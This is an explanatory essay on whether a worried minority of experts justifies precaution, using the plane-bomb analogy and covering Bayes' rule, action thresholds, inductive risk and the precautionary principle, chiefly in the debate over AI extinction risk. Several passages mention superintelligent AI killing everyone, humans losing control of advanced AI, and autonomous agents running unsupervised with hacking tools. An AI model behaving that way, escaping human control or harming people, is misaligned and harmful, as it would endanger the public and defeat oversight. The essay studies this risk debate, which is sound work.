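# Does a Worried Minority of Experts Justify Precaution? The Plane-Bomb Analogy and Small Probabilities of Catastrophe

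## The argument from the plane and the terms it uses

The plane comparison is an argument about how to act when experts disagree over a possible catastrophe, meaning a loss so large or irreversible that nobody can make it good. A passenger learns that some of the engineers who know an aircraft think it may carry a bomb or may crash. Most people would stay off that flight, even if the other engineers saw nothing wrong. Those who use the comparison conclude that a society should likewise take precautions when a sizeable minority of specialists warns of catastrophe, before the specialists have settled their disagreement. Climate writers have used the comparison, and since 2023 it has appeared mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI).

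### Two forms of the comparison

The crash form reached a wide audience in March 2023 through a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. In it, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. They then cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI academics and researchers. They wrote that half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10 percent or more.

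The idea is older than the essay. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, told Sandis in the interview *Nassim Nicholas Taleb* that a person can be 99 percent sure a plane will not crash and still refuse to ride in it, because people act on consequences as well as likelihoods. A contributor to Grist, an environmental news site, asked who would board a plane if the mechanic was only 95 percent sure that the engines would hold. Before the Paris climate meeting of 2015, 17 scientists and economists warned of a one-in-ten chance of 6°C of warming by 2100. The Independent reported that they compared accepting that risk to tolerating 10,000 fatal air crashes a day. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a short paper on public debate about risk, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts commercial traffic at about 100,000 flights a day, so 10,000 crashes would be one flight in ten.

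No printed original of the bomb version has been found, and it may circulate mainly in conversation. A similar argument appears in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They imagine physicists who can "grow" ever larger nuclear bombs without understanding them, while two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn of lethal radiation and one-third scoff.

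What the engineers are claiming depends on whether they warn of a bomb or a crash. An engineer who reports a bomb is asserting a fact that someone can check, while one who gives a 10 percent chance of a crash is reporting a degree of belief, and there may be nothing on board to search for.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. In Coxon's view, staff at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but felt locked in a race to build superintelligence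 first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making it pursue the goals its developers intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September.

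Axios offered a new version of the plane analogy in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Boeing's head of safety tells a passenger before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. The warning now comes from one insider responsible for safety instead of half a profession. It also concerns an aircraft that Boeing has yet to finish, so the passenger could safely take today's flight and still have good reason to object to the company's plans.

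According to a second article in Fortune (2026), more senior people had given much the same warning on at least four occasions since 2023, but this one reached a larger audience. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is called their p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put his at 10 to 20 percent. Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers such an event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

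Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing the development of frontier AI. According to *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted to pace it too. The crash version of the analogy stayed in popular use. On 30 November the newsletter writer BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the headline *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

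### The argument as premises

Written out, the reasoning behind all these versions has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A sizeable minority of experts believes that the danger is real.
2. Their belief gives an outsider a non-negligible credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that the danger is real.
3. The loss would be catastrophic.
4. Precaution costs far less than the expected loss (the probability of the loss multiplied by its size).
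5. So precaution is justified.

The philosopher Richard Chappell set out a similar argument about AI in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* and asked those who disagreed which premise they rejected. Objections to the plane argument can also be grouped by the premise the objector rejects.

Some critics of premise 1 doubt that the people giving the warnings are experts on what they are warning about. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a reply to the use of the 2022 survey, argues that nobody knows how to build human-level AI, so there is no aircraft or even a blueprint to inspect. This objection is somewhat weaker now that AI systems have become more autonomous and better at hacking, because researchers have something like prototypes to examine. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball instead questions the source of the warnings, treating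 the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Premise 2 is the most criticized. An expert's estimate of 10 percent may be sincere and still deserve no weight. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes giving such estimates as making up a number, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that Hubinger's figure has the appearance of scientific authority but no data behind it. Hinton partly agrees, having told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is offering a gut feeling. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa wrote in reply to the 2023 essay that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the AI estimates rest on neither. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts) includes expert opinion among its ten arguments. The main counterargument it gives is that none of the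 expert groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

Price's partial answer is that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. That is a reason to use rough numbers when a choice is unavoidable, but it does not make any particular number more reliable.

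Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 if the loss is extinction. But "doom" covers several outcomes. Some people who give a figure mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two people who both say 10 percent may be talking about different events.

Premise 4 looks obvious at the airport, where the passenger can take a later flight, but it needs more care in other cases. A precaution is worth only the part of the expected loss that it removes. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. If those competitors would carry on regardless, a company that held back might give up a great deal and remove little of the danger.

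Another objection accepts all four premises but disputes that the conclusion follows. If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, then a stranger could demand anything by telling a sufficiently terrible story, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The meaning of "precaution" is also open to dispute. Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, holds that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

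Someone can reject the premises and still want precaution. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants companies to stop building one narrow kind of agent, the kind that runs for days unsupervised with hacking tools, because of the ordinary harm it could do.

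### Credences, base rates and errors

Everyday words express credences badly. On the scale used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a 1-in-10 chance counts as "very unlikely". Skeptical Science's *Do the IPCC use alarmist language?* points out that an IPCC-style report would call a plane "very unlikely" to crash if its chance of crashing were slightly below 1 in 10. That wording sounds reassuring, but nobody who understood it would board the plane.

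A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. It gives a starting estimate before anyone considers the details of the present case. For example, a doctor who sees a patient with a headache already knows that very few headaches come from tumours. For commercial flying, Price assumes about three serious accidents a year, or very roughly one in every 10 million flights. Aviation has an obvious reference class, but a new technology may have several candidates, or none that everyone accepts.

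A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that was not real, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. A *missed warning* is a real danger that people dismissed or did not act on. Making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms and fewer missed warnings, and the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two institutions that make this choice differently. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

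Price's example of a missed warning is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Roger Boisjoly and four fellow engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that freezing weather made the launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Views of the risk also differed widely within NASA. Management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. But people remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, so this one case cannot show how often such warnings are right.

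*Expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1-in-50 chance of losing a £500 phone is an expected loss of £10. A plane with 200 people on board and a 10 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone has an expected loss of 20 lives, although on any one flight either everyone would die or no one would. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The *action threshold* is the probability of the loss above which this is true.

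### Bayes' rule

How far should a warning move the person who hears it? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its simplest version uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

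Suppose 1 aircraft in 1,000 has a serious hidden fault, and engineers raise the alarm over 80 percent of faulty aircraft and 2 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 80 divided by 2, or 40, so an alarm raises the odds of a fault from 1:999 to 40:999, a probability of just under 4 percent. Equivalently, among 100,000 aircraft, 100 have the fault. The engineers raise the alarm over 80 of these and over 1,998 sound aircraft, so 80 of the 2,078 alarms are real. Any given alarm is probably false, but few passengers would knowingly accept a 4 percent chance of a serious fault.

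The base rate matters as much as the warning. If the fault occurred in only 1 aircraft in 10 million, the same alarm would raise its probability to about 1 in 250,000. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because people who hear the same experts start from very different base rates.

Doubts about motive belong in the likelihood ratio. If engineers would raise the alarm whatever the state of the aircraft, perhaps because alarms brought them attention or money, the ratio would be 1 and the alarm would change nothing. Giansiracusa complains that AI experts benefit when AI seems powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing by calling flying risky. This amounts to claiming that the ratio for AI warnings is low. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or fear marketing before a stock market listing. A gaffe would be stronger evidence than marketing,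 because Hubinger would have been speaking against his employer's interest. The number of views is not evidence in either case, so someone who already knew Hinton's estimate had little reason to become more worried because Coxon's post had spread.

### Three claims about divided experts

Discussions of the plane often run together three different statements about the experts. Take 100 engineers.

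In the first case, 10 of the engineers are certain that the plane will crash and the other 90 are certain that it will not. The average probability is 10 percent, but no engineer gives that estimate. Either the 10 know something that the 90 do not, or they have made a mistake, so the sensible course is to ask what they saw. The bomb form fits this case well because a search of the hold could show which group is right.

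In the second case, all 100 engineers say 10 percent. The average is the same, but there is no disagreement to investigate. Asking more engineers would be pointless because they share the same uncertainty, which only new evidence about the aircraft could reduce.

In the third, half of the engineers say at least 10 percent, so the average could be anywhere from 5 percent to nearly 55 percent. It is lowest if 50 engineers say exactly 10 percent and the rest say zero, and highest if 50 are certain of a crash and the rest say just under 10 percent.

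Harari and colleagues' claim about the 2022 survey is of the third kind, and it also depends on which survey question is used. Nolan reported that the typical respondent gave 5 percent when asked about AI advances in general and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. A mean can also overstate the typical answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, the median answer to the general question was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some respondents gave far higher figures.

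## The view that high stakes lower the bar for action

People who favour precaution think the loss from an AI catastrophe would be so large that a sensible person would act even if its probability were far below 5 percent. They therefore do not need to settle whether the right figure is 5, 10 or 16 percent.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Price's slogan for the principle is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a phrase as quotable as "correlation is not causation", because well-qualified commentators kept forgetting the point. His main example was a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described warnings of extinction as fearmongering. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) had already called it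 irresponsible for such an influential journal to dismiss the risk this way.

Price takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but he argues that dismissing the danger requires much stronger support than warning of it. Wrongly dismissing it could kill eight billion people, while wrongly taking it seriously would waste some money and attention. Someone who wants to drop the subject therefore has to show that the danger is extremely improbable, while someone who wants it investigated only has to show that nobody has done so. Price compares this with the heavier burden on the prosecution in a criminal trial. He would be sceptical even of real experts who dismiss the risk, unless they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

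Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is an upper limit because far more people would die. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing 200 passengers is an expected loss of 0.00002 lives, while the same chance of losing everyone on Earth is an expected loss of 800. But passengers accept the risk of flying to get somewhere, and Price's limit leaves out what people would gain from AI. It is a better guide to when a danger deserves investigation, which takes few resources, than to when to stop developing a technology.

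In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) says he thinks superintelligence is only a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He concludes that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival, he thinks even a 1 percent chance within a decade is enough to warrant urgent investigation and some precautions.

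Chappell's 1 percent is the chance that the technology arrives, which is higher than the chance that it kills everyone. If a reader thinks superintelligence would have a 1-in-10 chance of causing extinction, his minimum figure implies an overall risk of 1 in 1,000, which is still enough to justify action in his view. His earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* treats any figure from about 0.1 to 5 percent for a global existential catastrophe this century as reasonable, though he admits that these numbers are made up. He gets this range by dividing his belief among several ways of estimating the risk. Humanity's long survival suggests a low risk, while the worries of AI experts and the displacement of earlier hominids by more intelligent competitors suggest a higher one. Anyone who can't rule out the methods that give higher estimates has to give them some weight, and even a little weight keeps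 the average well above zero.

He also imagines living near a nuclear power station. He would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000 and would still want the station to employ safety engineers. But he rejects the idea that 99.9 percent of the world's resources should go to preventing catastrophes.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and would shut down the whole field at a 5 percent chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Their supplement If Anyone Builds It collects estimates from prominent researchers, including about 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio and 70 percent from Daniel Kokotajlo, but warns against taking them literally. They write that people in Silicon Valley trade such figures a bit like baseball cards and lose sight of what they mean. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the figures as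 reports of an emergency by people throughout the field. A plane passenger who heard engineers give estimates of 5, 20 and 70 percent would get off without waiting to learn which was right.

They also object to p(doom) because a single number does not show whether the speaker thinks nobody can prevent the disaster or thinks people could prevent it but will not. The difference matters for precaution because people have a reason to spend anything on reducing a danger only if they can reduce it.

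### Deriving the action threshold

Chappell's research programme and a worldwide shutdown have very different costs, so they cannot share the same bar. The bar for any particular precaution depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability of the loss if nobody acts
- *L*, the size of the loss
- *C*, the cost of the precaution
- *r*, the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*, but someone has to pay *C* whether or not the danger was real. The precaution therefore saves *rpL* on average and is worth taking when

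*rpL > C*, which is the same as *p > C/(rL)*.

The quantity *C/(rL)* is the action threshold.

Suppose an airline can search a plane for $200,000, including the cost of the delay, and the search would find any bomb, so *r* is 1. Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, 200 deaths are a loss of $2 billion, not counting the aircraft. The threshold is $200,000 divided by $2 billion, or 1 in 10,000. A passenger or an airline that put the chance of a bomb at 1 in 1,000 would think a bomb very unlikely but should still pay for the search.

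The threshold also shows when to ignore a warning. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the chance that the aircraft had a serious fault after an alarm was just under 4 percent. If the fault would destroy the plane and a $200,000 inspection would find it, that chance is nearly 400 times the threshold. When the fault was much rarer, the chance after the same alarm was only about 1 in 250,000. The expected loss would then be $8,000, far too little to justify the inspection.

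The threshold is higher for precautions that are less effective or more expensive. If the search found only one bomb in ten, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000. Grounding many aircraft at a cost of $200 million to prevent the same single loss would make sense only if the probability of that loss were above 1 in 10. Some precautions also create dangers of their own, which should be counted against them.

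This kind of calculation often counts against precaution. Mark Stewart, an academic who studies infrastructure, applied it to full-body scanners at American airports. He assumed that a successful attack would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. On average, he found that terrorists would have to mount more than one attack every two years from American airports for the scanners to be worth their cost. To be 90 percent certain that they were, one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year. Although an attack could cause very large losses, the scanners reduced the risk too little to justify their cost.

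Jones finds a much stronger case for spending on AI risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year to eliminate it, but only about half a percent if the spending removed just a tenth of the risk. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

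Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The Covid-19 response shows that a country will pay a great deal when people are already dying, but not that it paid the right amount. Quality Digest reported that Jones leaves that question open and concludes only that large spending to prevent deaths is easy to justify.

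### How much evidence is enough

The threshold is useful to someone who already has a probability, and philosophers of science have made a similar argument about the evidence behind that probability. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner used examples from factory quality control, where anyone would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

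The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that scientists take this risk long before they announce a conclusion. When they choose a stricter level of statistical significance, for instance, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both.

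Douglas's main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, kept a fourth group unexposed, and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of researchers looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A scientist who is unsure about a slide must still classify it as cancerous or not. Calling too many slides cancerous leads to needless regulation, while calling too few leaves people exposed to a dangerous chemical. Douglas adds in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

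One reply is that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to others. The engineers would say "1 in 1,000" and the passenger would decide whether to board. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right, and so must again judge whether the evidence is good enough. Douglas agrees that error estimates only push the judgement back one level. MacGillivray (2019) disagrees in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He thinks that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is a poor model for risk assessment, and that assessors can remain neutral about values.

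Whichever side is right, a passenger who hears a warning has to avoid counting the severity of a crash twice. An engineer may sound the alarm on thin evidence because a crash would be terrible. The passenger double-counts if they take that alarm for a confident finding and then also apply a low threshold for the same reason. They can avoid this by asking the engineers how probable they think a crash is, or by finding out how often their alarms are false. Inductive risk can justify acting on a weak warning, but high stakes don't make the warning more likely to be true.

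### How far to trust a reassurance

Experts who say that there is nothing to worry about can also be wrong, and this matters most when they give a very small probability. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

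*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*.

The report gives only *P(X | A)*, which is one in a billion. Suppose its argument has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The first term is then slightly less than one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

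A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They describe three kinds of error. A calculation can fail, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

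Their main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. An influential safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, but observers would see a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets were destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

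Some reassurances are stronger than any human argument could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the argument for this figure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it were flawed was 1 in a billion, the overall risk would be 1 in 10 trillion, which is tiny but far larger than Mangano's figure.

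One objection that Ord and colleagues consider is that uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. They accept this in general but reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise a great deal and can fall by almost nothing. An estimate of 10 percent can move substantially in either direction, so their argument undermines extreme confidence that AI is safe but does not support a p(doom) of 10 percent.

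Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also think safety assessments can be made more reliable by adding independent arguments, since it is less likely that all of them are wrong. The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three. They apply the method to their own paper as well. If there were a 90 percent chance that they were mistaken and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

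The chance of catastrophe if the reassuring argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety case. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without further argument, but said few people would claim to know the actual figure.

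### Objections to Chappell's argument

A precaution passes the threshold only if it works, its cost is known at least roughly, and the probability is credible. When Chappell posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, readers questioned two of these conditions.

An AI researcher who writes as fergusq objected that precaution would achieve little even if the risk were 1 percent. Fergusq argued that companies, universities and some governments already work on the problem, that nobody can study a technology that does not exist, and that governments would not know what to regulate unless they banned AI research altogether. This amounts to claiming that *r* is close to zero. If the $200,000 search found fewer than one bomb in 10,000, it would not be worth its cost even on a plane that certainly had a bomb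 on board.

Chappell replied that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment. Another reader, David Mathers, was unsure how much effective altruists should give to it but thought that society should spend something. Neither reply shows that the work reduces the risk. The objection is weaker against the part of Chappell's conclusion about research, because research is one way to find out whether any precaution would work. It has also weakened as AI systems have become more capable, since researchers can now test safety measures on systems closer to the ones they worry about.

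The harm that the larger proposals would do is also hard to estimate. The price of a research programme is easy to state. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, halting its development would mean that some people die waiting for the cures, and nobody knows how many. At a 5 percent risk of extinction, the harm would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit of a shutdown that worked. A shutdown that some countries ignored might remove much less of the risk.

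Vasco Grilo accepted the reasoning about stakes but disputed the probability, guessing that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million. Grilo favoured some research and precaution but did not think more was urgent. The argument of Ord and colleagues applies directly to this estimate. If there is a 1 percent chance that Grilo's reasoning is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times Grilo's guess. Grilo could reasonably ask what the 1-in-1,000 figure is based on.

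Fergusq also put the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade at far less than 1 percent, and cited Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas about the Analytical Engine, an early design for a mechanical computer. A general-purpose electronic computer did not arrive for another hundred years. Chappell replied that people in the 1840s could have been right to see a 1 percent chance of continued rapid progress while being 99 percent sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. The distinction is sound, but it makes the estimate hard to test. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that a decade without superintelligence would not refute an estimate of 2 percent or one of 1 in 50,000.

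The commenters then argued about deference to experts. Mathers had suggested that nobody should be nearly certain about a hard question on which other intelligent people disagree. Fergusq wanted to judge the arguments rather than the people making them. Mathers answered that anyone's judgement of an argument can be wrong, so a careful person moves some way towards the experts' view even while disagreeing with it. Bouchard agreed about climate science, which has an established expert community, but noted that people make the same appeal to humility in support of UFOs. Bouchard also asked whether the existence of more than a billion Hindus means that an outsider should give Hindu metaphysics more than a 1 percent chance of being correct.

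Mathers replied that advanced AI, unlike supernatural claims, does not conflict with known science, and that Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers are worried. But Mathers conceded that it was not obvious whether predictions of AI's near future rest on enough real expertise to deserve deference.

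## The view that policy should guard against the worst credible forecast

If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, a government that wants to apply the action threshold has to decide whom to believe, and there may be no accepted way to do that. Some philosophers, lawyers and economists think the government can act without settling on a single probability. They think it should take the worst forecast by a credible expert and choose the policy that would do least badly if that forecast were right.

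*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is aversion to ambiguity, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is a preference for giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Disagreement among experts makes the probabilities ambiguous, so the case for precaution here depends mainly on the first reason.

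### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. Governments adopted the best-known version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding one at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) divides such rules into three parts: the damage that triggers them, the evidence they require and the remedy they prescribe.

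| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | May fall short of full scientific certainty | May leave some causes and effects unproven |
| Response | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |

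The Rio wording rules out lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing. A government could comply with it and still decline to act because the measures cost too much. The Wingspread wording calls for action and does not mention cost. If some engineers suspected a bomb, an airline following Rio could not refuse to search the plane merely because the engineers had no proof, while an airline following Wingspread would have to take precautions and show that the plane was safe.

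Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, calls the Rio version weak because it is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His example of a strong version is the declaration of the 1994 European conference Seas at Risk, under which even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. That rule ignores the activity's benefits and the dangers of the alternatives. The Wingspread version is weak if the proponent of an activity only has to show that its likely benefits exceed its costs, and strong if the proponent must show that it carries no risk of serious harm.

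Critics call the weak version trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty. But Clarke notes that some people have wanted regulators to count only conclusively established risks, and the weak version rules that out. However, it doesn't help a government choose between two policies that both have uncertain results.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurd choices. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should take the tedious job.

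Defenders of maximin accept that this is the wrong answer and restrict the rule to special circumstances. Gardiner (2004), writing about climate ethics, takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The people deciding lack the relevant probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept.

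An ordinary flight does not meet the condition about probabilities, because the accident record provides reliable ones. But if some of the engineers warn about a particular aircraft, the record for all flights is a poor guide to its risk, and the passenger may not know how often such warnings are false. If there is another flight in three hours, the passenger gains very little by boarding now and could die. All three conditions then hold, and maximin leads to the sensible choice, which is to wait. They would not all hold for a surgeon carrying a donor organ that would not last until the next flight.

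Even in the easy case, the passenger could also die on the later flight. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer either. In a later paper, Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes should count. Clarke reports that Gardiner admits to little progress in separating realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

Gardiner thinks there is a reasonable case for applying the rule to climate change. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. The usual estimate of the cost of stabilising emissions was about 2 percent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062.

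The condition about gains is harder for new technologies to meet. Clarke's test case is genetically modified (GM) crops, whose supporters hope they will give the world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops probably won't do this, or that other methods could. Gardiner treats that reply as an argument that there is little to gain. Clarke finds this implausible, because the opponents plainly care about feeding people. However, the condition concerns only gains beyond what the safe option provides. Someone who cares a great deal about food may still care very little about GM crops if ordinary farming would do as well. Clarke's objection is stronger when a technology offers a benefit that nothing else can.

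Advanced AI meets two of the conditions, because there is no accident record from which to estimate probabilities and extinction is an unacceptable outcome. But many people expect large gains from AI, including new medicines, so a permanent halt fails the condition about gains unless safer methods could deliver most of them. A short pause comes closer to meeting that condition because it would only delay the gains, although some medicines would then arrive too late for some patients.

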